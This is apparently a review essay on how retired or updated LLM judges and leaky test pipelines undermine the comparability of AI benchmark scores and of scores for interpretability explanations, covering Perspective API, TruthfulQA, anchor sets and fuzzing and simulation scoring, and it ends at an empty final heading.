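According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check the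 measurements in these papers by rerunning the classifier.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The files contain record identifiers, scores and query details, but not the texts, which readers have to get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

The release lets researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. It can't supply a score for a new model's output, and a snapshot made shortly before the shutdown doesn't recover the version used in a 2021 paper. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend the release only for historical comparison, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data. They found no replacement that offers both a fixed version and a clear statement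 of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has a model name that always points to the latest version.

Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools. Its long list of known faults doesn't show that the competing tools are better.

### TruthfulQA loses its judge

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its developers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 model Curie to label answers as true or false. The resulting grading model ran only on OpenAI's servers. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told developers that they would need to train replacements to keep using such models after January 4, 2024.

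Researchers replaced the judge in different ways. *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025) prompted GPT-4, each with its own instructions. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) trained a judge from Llama 3 8B, a model with downloadable weights, and reported 93% accuracy on truthfulness. The Allen Institute for AI (allenai) trained one from Llama 2 7B and released it for anyone to download.

Anyone with a copy of the downloadable judge can keep using it, but its developers warn that it may fail on questions outside the original set. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared several truthfulness judges with human verdicts. The judge based on Gemma 2 9B did best, and the one based on Llama 2 7B did worst, with very poor results in Basque and Galician. Two papers can therefore both report "TruthfulQA truthfulness" but use different measures. To compare an older model fairly with a newer one, researchers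 need the older model's stored answers so that one judge can grade both sets.

More benchmarks will soon lose the models that grade them. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it lists the notice date for the last four as October 14, only three months before the shutdown. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have used GPT-4o as a judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector published in June, uses GPT-4o mini as its judge throughout.

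### Three ways a new judge can differ

When a judge has to change, how far can old and new scores be compared? Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, published in October, describe a judge's score for an item x as:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w·z(x) is the weighted sum. The offset b makes the judge more lenient or severe on every item. The function g turns the result into a mark on the final scale, and a higher input never gives a lower mark.

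Suppose a judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3. Proposal P gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while proposal Q gets 5 and 9. The table shows what can happen when a new version replaces this judge.

| Judge | P | Q | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6.8 | 6.2 | |
| New origin: b rises by 1 | 7.8 | 7.2 | Recalibrate by subtracting 1 |
| New order: the weights become 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | Re-score the old items with the new judge |
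| Lost resolution: g is nearly flat | 7 | 7 | Withhold the new judge |

After a change of origin, a simple conversion makes old and new scores comparable. No conversion works after a change of order, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones. After a loss of resolution, the new scores lack the information needed for a conversion. Outsiders can't observe z or w directly, so they must infer the kind of change from the pattern of scores.

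### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of judges with downloadable weights on 348 machine-learning research proposals. They set aside 48 as anchors, including some known to be sound and others flawed. The first two rows of results below come from the other proposals.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.45 more lenient |
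| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Excess over reruns of the same version | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors, in SD | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Main change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. The fault lay in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and on a set of code reviews the new version could still tell good from bad. When nearly all scores are tied, any list of the top 30% is largely arbitrary, and the 59% turnover was only 14 points higher than the turnover between two runs of the same version.

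Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 SD lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 SD higher. A stretched scale could produce that pattern without changing the order of any proposals. Kendall's τ, which measures rank agreement, is better evidence of reordering. It was 0.51 between the Gemma versions, lower than between two runs of either version. Between the Qwen versions it was 0.61, again lower than between runs of the same version. By the paper's rule for detecting a change of order, the proposals scored with the old Qwen version therefore need re-scoring too, and the label "origin" describes only Qwen's main change.

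Giving both versions of a judge the same facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap between them, so differences in knowledge don't explain much of it. Newer judges aren't always stricter, though people often assume they are. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 in a later test. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma both separated sound anchors from flawed ones much more clearly than the old versions did, so a new judge can be better even though its scores aren't comparable with the old one's.

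### Does an upgrade make a better judge?

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges' verdicts with reference labels on four datasets. The judges were Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases. Only two of 18 steps from one model to the next brought a statistically reliable gain. Both were from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on different datasets, and on one of these accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax steps made a reliable difference.

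Two equally accurate judges aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on about 85% of pairs but they make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on about 30% of all pairs. Upgrading the judge doesn't remove known biases either. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

### A test for silent drift

"Silent drift" usually means that a provider changes a model without telling anyone. Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested the narrower hypothesis that a new version would grade more harshly or leniently while agreeing with human graders as well as before. Someone who monitored only agreement would miss such a change.

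Twelve judges graded 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the audit compared five pairs of versions.

| Version change | Average shift, in points | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Unclear |

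All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases, so the audit did not confirm the hypothesis. It compared versions with different names, so it provides little evidence of how often providers change a model under the same name. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same 12 essays at three points during the study. The check instead detected a withdrawal, when all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had cut off access partway through the study.

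The shifts are large enough to mislead a school. One that graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see average scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

Scores can differ between runs even when the grading model has not changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) sums up earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Rounding and batching probably cause the remaining changes, as they do in the tested models.

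How consistently a judge grades the same answers depends on the judge and the task. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found values of 0.27 to 0.56 for three open models.

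Even a small amount of this noise can matter for a leaderboard. *MÖVE* repeated its judge's grading ten times on samples of 200 items. The uncertainty was too small for good models to be mistaken for bad ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Averaging several runs of a grading model reduces the random variation in its scores but doesn't remove that version's bias. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made essay scores more consistent, but they were still less accurate than a second trained human's. To measure the effect of a version change, a researcher should run the old model twice and check whether the new model's scores differ from the old model's by more than the two old runs differ from each other.

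### Keeping the old judge

The surest way to keep a judge is to download one with open weights. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs four popular benchmarks with any judge the user chooses and stores the settings, software versions and every verdict. In the paper's tests, the open model Gemma 4 31B matched human preferences about as well as the closed model Gemini 3.1 Flash, at roughly half the cost. Agreement was low for both, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the researchers' own labels reached only 0.2. JudgeArena uses its own grading prompt, so its scores aren't comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, and switching to it causes a one-time loss of comparability with older results.

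A frozen judge can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to mathematics problems and tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. All nine combinations of model and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training explains at least part of the loss, though stronger models' answers may also be harder to grade. The judges also scored up to 10 points lower on questions they hadn't seen in training.

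Benchmark maintainers have to choose between a stable judge and an up-to-date one, unless they keep the tested models' answers and can grade them all again. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer answers were usually almost as good at grading older ones, which makes re-scoring with a new judge more practical.

A dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is the next best option for a closed model. But OpenAI has listed this one for shutdown in January, so choosing a dated version keeps the grader fixed only until the provider withdraws it.

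Stored verdicts remain useful after the judge model is no longer available, provided its full replies are stored too. In one experiment, Yang, Hou and Yang had two judges debate each verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. Their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round reply, so some of the improvement may have come from later replies being readable. Because the software saved the verdicts but not the replies, the researchers can't tell how much without rerunning the experiment.

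### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed set of outputs that a benchmark's maintainers grade again whenever the grading model may have changed. Pozzobon and colleagues proposed this for HELM in 2023. Each time a new model was added, HELM's maintainers would re-score the anchors, and if the scores had changed, they would re-score every model. If they could not re-score a model, they would mark its old result as outdated or remove it.

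A set of anchors can be small. In Sunkavalli's data, grading 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Anchors that people have also graded can be used for recalibration. With 100 human-graded essays for each version, recalibration removed the false 133-point decline on average, although a single recalibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

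Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 gradings of anchors to choose among their three remedies before a new judge goes into use. They check first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the order has changed, and finally whether a simple recalibration is enough.

The anchors have to resemble the material the judge will grade. Gemma 4 seemed 0.30 SD stricter on Zhang and Yang's anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on the other proposals. For GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, which was 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the rest. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 33% of the other proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and recalibrating with the anchors reduced this only to 19%. Maintainers also need to collect the old judge's anchor scores before the provider withdraws it, which for Perspective means by the end of December.

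### Did the product change, or the judge?

Companies also use judges to monitor their AI products. When the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes using anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already graded. In the main set-up, the judge grades one of 200 anchors after every fifth product answer. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on them changes, the judge must have changed.

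To decide whether the gap has moved, Li calculates g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2 for each anchor, with both scores between 0 and 1. The average of g before monitoring starts is q. A running total begins at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by:

1 + λ(q − g)

The method sets λ, the size of the bet that the judge has become stricter, before the anchor's new score is known. Each anchor then multiplies a running total by a factor. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1 and the total seldom becomes large. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1, and a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 lower. Then g is 0.4, each factor is 1.1, and the total passes 100 after 49 anchors. A second total, with the sign of the bet reversed, detects whether the judge has become more lenient.

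With five grading criteria there are ten totals. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%, no matter how often someone checks them. In Li's simulations, the usual method of repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of answers after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. With only 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the full set-up detected it in 50 of 60.

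Blame was easier to assign correctly in that test, because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. Li also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly blamed the product in the other 10. With too few anchors, the method can blame the product for a change in the judge, which can be worse than missing the change. In a test with an artificial shift, the smaller anchor set led to this error in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

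In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse, but the method counts "judge" as the right verdict in all 120. A company that gets this verdict still has to regrade the product's answers with a judge it trusts.

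## Explanation scores: how they are computed and what inspecting them revealed

An explanation score measures how well a written description of a component inside a model predicts what that component does. Usually one language model writes the description and another grades it, so these scores can have all the judge errors described earlier. They also depend on software that builds a small test for each component by choosing texts, cutting them to length and sometimes marking words in them. Two audits in 2026 found that this software can change scores by more than the differences researchers are trying to measure.

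### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Researchers want to describe a neuron by what makes its activation high, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them.

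A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull the concepts apart. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form. It takes the list of activations at one layer, x, turns it into a longer list, h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training process looks for values that make this sum small:

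‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is the sum of the entries of h, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this effect. Each entry of h is a feature, and ideally each feature stands for one concept. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder for the language model Apertus-8B. It turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which about 160 are active on an average token.

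Nobody can describe 65,536 features by hand, so researchers automate the work. They also use the resulting scores to compare autoencoder designs, or architectures.

### From a feature to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and others later applied it to autoencoder features. It has four steps:

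1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the feature is on every token.
2. Show some of the most strongly activating texts to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, with new texts and no activations.
4. Compare the scorer's answers with the recorded activations.

Suppose a feature is active on words such as "ocean" and "sea", and the explainer describes it as "words for large bodies of water". Researchers use several scores to test this description.

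| Score | What the scorer does | How the answers become a number |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token | Correlation with the true activations |
| Detection | Says whether a text activates the feature | Share of correct answers, often balanced |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked words in a text fit the description | Share of correct answers, often balanced |
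| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the description | Average precision |

The simulation score is a correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens in the test:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages. If the true activations on "They crossed the ocean" are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the scorer predicts 0, 2, 0 and 6, then r is 32/√(48 × 24), or 0.94. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the score measures whether the scorer predicts where the feature is more active, but not how active it is.

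Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of active examples answered "yes" + share of inactive examples answered "no")

Always giving the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of examples. Some papers instead report the area under a curve (AUC), which equals this score when the scorer answers only yes or no.

Purity checks whether a feature is also active on things the description leaves out. The harness ranks the texts by their true activation, highest first. For each text that fits the description, it computes the share of fitting texts from the top of the ranking through that one, then averages these shares. If only the texts ranked first and third fit, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

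Van der Ben and colleagues and the website Neuronpedia use the name "fuzzing" for different tests. The paper's test puts the wrong marks in texts that activate the feature, while Neuronpedia's puts them in texts that don't. The paper also defines simulation as a prediction for every token, but its prompt is for one number per text. Readers can notice this mismatch only because the paper includes its prompts.

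Bills and colleagues used GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so repeating their simulations depends on OpenAI continuing to offer the same version. Their arithmetic can still be checked without GPT-4, because they released the predictions and the true activations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed the published scores of 400 neurons from these files and matched every one to within rounding error.

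### What a fixed answer can earn

One of the eight measures that *SAEBench* applies to more than 200 autoencoders is a detection score. The test set for each feature has 14 texts: ten random ones, two with the highest activations, and two sampled so that texts with stronger activations are more likely to be chosen. *SAEBench* describes the score as the accuracy of the predictions.

If none of the ten random texts activates the feature and the score is plain accuracy, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets 10/14, or 71%, without reading the description. A scorer that finds two of the four active texts and raises no false alarms gets 12/14, or 86%. Their balanced accuracies would be 50% and 75%. A reader who assumes that guessing scores 50% would therefore overrate both scorers.

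The problem is worse when all the texts are random. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain no text that activates it, so always answering "does not fire" looks perfect. Always answering "fires" also looks perfect for a feature that is active almost everywhere.

Their alternative is to show the scorer three texts with low, medium and high activation and give credit only if it ranks them in the exact order, which happens one time in six by guessing. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the medium and high cases. The ranking score was higher for the correct description on all 80 features, a score based on predicted activation levels was higher on 67, and yes-or-no scores were higher on at most 22. Yes-or-no scores do badly here because they count both medium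 and high activations as "active".

Averaging over features also affects the result. In a typical autoencoder in the study, which had thousands of features, the ten that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. A plain average weights each of those ten the same as a feature that hardly ever fires. The quarter of features that contributed most scored 61.8% on the ranking test, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant in two of the seven architectures.

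Karvonen and colleagues wanted every measure in *SAEBench* to be deterministic and reproducible, but its scorer is GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI plans to withdraw in January.

### How much of the score comes from the pipeline?

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published a test of whether these scores are stable enough to compare papers. They used two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and all four scores. Google's Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

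- the corpus, or collection of texts: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw: five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

For comparison, they scored three autoencoder architectures with the rest of the pipeline fixed. The table shows the percentage of variation in scores that each factor explained, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

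| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Pipeline choices together outweighed architecture in all eight cases. Some percentages in the paper's text differ from those in its table (for example, Pythia's simulation draws are 59% in the text and 50% in the table), but the conclusion is the same with either set.

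The exact shares are less informative than the overall pattern. They add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between features. They also depend on the conditions the researchers chose. Computer code is very unlike Wikipedia, so a study comparing two collections of news articles would probably find a smaller effect of corpus.

To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

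reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If one feature always scores 0.8 and another always scores 0.4, the coefficient is 1. If both vary between 0.4 and 0.8 from run to run, the coefficient is about 0, and a single score is weak evidence of which feature has the better description. The researchers count values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Pythia again ranks first on this measure.

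| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which is reassuring. Changing the texts made every score unreliable.

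Fuzzing had low reliability in every row, partly because its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing. If almost every feature scores near 0.5, there are few real differences for a second run to reproduce. This is a serious fault in this version of fuzzing, but other versions may not have it, since Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores average about 0.84.

### Noise, or features that belong to one kind of text?

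A low coefficient across corpora can reflect differences between the corpora rather than noise in the score. A feature that responds only to code, for example, should score differently on an encyclopedia. Descriptions can also change with the corpus. One Pythia feature got descriptions about diseases and infections on the web pages and Wikipedia, and about computer viruses on code. Both are sensible, and the simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88.

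The draws isolate noise better because they all come from the same corpus. For one algebra feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same description five times, roughly "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the descriptions' simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. This variation is noise, since neither the feature nor the meaning of the description changed. Checking whether descriptions agree therefore doesn't show whether their scores agree.

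Something odd happened in the draws, though. Each average covers more than 150 features, so luck in choosing the texts should nearly cancel out. These are the average simulation scores:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages vary widely, and those of the two models rise and fall together. Independent random draws wouldn't produce this pattern, but a shared random seed might if it picked texts of the same rank in the same order for every feature in both models. Part of the "draw" variance may therefore come from the experiment's code. The coefficient for draws also counts a shift that affects all features equally as unreliability, which helps explain its negative values.

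Rankings give independent evidence of instability, since a score shift shared by all features can't change their order. Between draws, the overlap in the ten features with the best simulation scores was 0.82 times what two random lists would show for Pythia, and 0.97 times for Apertus. Picking the ten "best-explained" features after a single draw is therefore almost the same as picking at random. Between paraphrases, the overlap was 28 times the chance level for Pythia and 44 times for Apertus.

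Van der Ben and colleagues argue that the corpus results also contain noise, because scores were unstable even between two similar corpora, the Pile and the general web pages. The evidence for this is weaker, because the overlap they quote for that pair, 0.68 times chance, is the same as the average for Pythia over all pairs of corpora in their table. The figure may therefore not describe this pair in particular.

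Their study covers one scorer and one layer of each model. They propose that papers report at least the following:

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of active texts and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The reliability coefficient, the overlap of top features, or both |

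They also suggest repeating the test with new draws before comparing architectures. A coefficient below 0.5, or an overlap of top features less than twice the chance level, is a reason for caution.

The checklist leaves out the scorer, its prompt and how the researchers made the inactive examples. In December 2026, Chen showed how much the inactive examples can matter.

### Scoring without reading the description

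Neuronpedia publishes feature descriptions and the results of past scoring runs. A typical fuzzing run for the small language model GPT-2 has 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones, each 17 tokens long. The software marks some tokens in every text and asks the scorer whether the marked tokens fit the description.

In an active text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that text. An inactive text has no active tokens, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active text, rounded up. This average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold.

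Suppose every active text has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches 30% of the maximum, so each active text gets one mark. Each inactive text gets three. Anyone can then tell the two kinds apart by counting marks, without knowing what the feature is about. In the GPT-2 runs, active texts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

Chen turned this into a rule that answers "no" if a text has exactly n marks, where n is the number of marks on the inactive texts, and "yes" otherwise. Chen supplies n to the rule, a large hint that the scorers never receive. Two other rules don't use n. One answers "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in its run. The other answers "yes" if the marks form one unbroken stretch.

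Chen devised the two unaided rules after seeing the data, so their first results are biased upward. To correct for this, Chen froze both rules, registered a plan in advance and tested the rules on 500 new features. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Rule or scorer | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma-2-2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, with n supplied | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
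| Count, without n | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| One unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Stored model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

On GPT-2, all three rules scored higher than the language models that had read the descriptions. The result for Google's Gemma is unresolved because only 27 stored runs were available. The count rule scored clearly higher than the stored scorers when n was supplied, but without n its lead was 0.044 (95% interval −0.134 to 0.171), so the true difference could lie in either direction.

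Other public test sets contain similar clues. Neuronpedia's software derives from an EleutherAI package whose current version is called delphi. When Chen rebuilt delphi's examples, every inactive text had a mark at the 25th of 32 tokens, compared with 4.3% of the active texts. A rule based only on that position scored 0.978.

Simulation tests can also reveal where the activation peaks. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples around the token with the highest activation, so 91% of active examples peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.73. On another set of 49 features, this rule scored 0.72, while a commercial model called Jev scored 0.48 using the real descriptions.

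In OpenAI's files from 2023, the clue is the order of the texts, because the five with the highest activations come first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not given the order, so it couldn't have used this clue. The comparison shows how easily a rule that contains no information about a neuron can match a respectable-looking score.

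### Did the clues change anyone's conclusions?

Chen tested whether one of the original scorers, Llama 3.1 70B, had relied on the marks in the test data. Chen gave the inactive texts the same pattern of marks as the active ones and ran Llama again. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, the level of guessing, but Llama's fell by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks.

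The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue, whether the central token was marked. Active texts usually have that mark, and Gemini accepted those without it 24 percentage points less often. For Llama the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. Texts without a central mark may also be harder to judge. Chen couldn't rerun Gemini because Google had withdrawn it in June 2026. Scores from the substitute, an open Gemma model, rose by 0.028 with the new marks, but a quarter of its replies were unreadable.

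The clues could still matter if they changed which features or autoencoders rank highest. Chen compared Jev's rankings of 49 features on Neuronpedia's examples and on new examples without the position clue, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between Jev's scores on the old examples and the position rule's scores was lower, at 0.51. Under the criterion registered in advance, these results did not show that the clue had distorted the ranking.

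This is weak reassurance, because when Chen planted an artificial position clue in the new examples, the same test never reported harm in 200 trials at any dose tried. The planted clue raised Jev's scores but hardly changed the order of the features, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch a real reordering.

Chen also checked one published comparison, between autoencoders with about 16,000 and 131,000 features, which had fuzzing scores of 0.73 and 0.76. Removing the marking clue changed the gap between them by only 0.004 when Llama did the scoring. But Llama's scores put the smaller autoencoder slightly ahead both with and without the clue, by a margin that could be chance, so they did not reproduce the published order. Chen concludes that the published rankings have not been shown to be wrong, but the evidence doesn't confirm them either. It does undermine the level of a score.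 A rule that ignores the description can score above 0.84, so a score that high doesn't prove that a description is good.

### A stricter test

Chen proposes accepting a score as evidence about a description only if it passes two conditions:

score(f, e) > S

score(f, e′) ≤ S

Here f is the scorer, e is the real description and e′ is a shuffled one from a different feature. S is the best score that any rule from a list fixed in advance achieves on the same examples without using a description. The first condition shows that the scorer does better than the clues alone would allow, and the second shows that this advantage disappears with the wrong description.

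Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Chen built new test sets from web text to see whether any scorer could pass. Each feature had five active and five random passages. Each active passage was 64 tokens long, and the feature's activation could peak anywhere in it.

| Scorer or rule | Correlation with real description | With shuffled description |
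|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Always predict the centre | 0.003 | n/a |

Both models clearly used the descriptions. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed its design or training data, so Jev is itself a black-box evaluator. The Llama result is more useful to outsiders, because anyone can download that model and repeat the test.

S covers only the rules that somebody thought to try, and a cleverer rule could raise it. For marks, there is a mathematical limit. If TV is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive texts (0 if they follow the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap), then every rule that reads only the marks obeys:

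BA ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

Drawing both sets of marks from one distribution makes TV zero, so no such rule can beat guessing on average. This protects better than listing rules, since a list may be incomplete. Chen recommends it along with cutting the texts at random points, which removes the position clue.

One clue remains in any test that mixes active and random texts. A scorer can earn part of its correlation by recognising which texts are active, even if it can't tell which words are responsible. The correlation splits exactly into two parts:

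r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

In the first part, r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average. In the second, r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted averages. The numbers η and η̂, between 0 and 1, measure how much the true and predicted activations vary between texts. The within-text part contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331, so most of its score reflects finding the right words within each text.

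The split also affects how Jev compares with GPT-4. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 0.160, but about three quarters of that lead came from telling texts apart. When Chen used rank correlation instead, the lead disappeared. Reporting only the average scores would make Jev look better at locating active words than the evidence supports.

### What the audit needed

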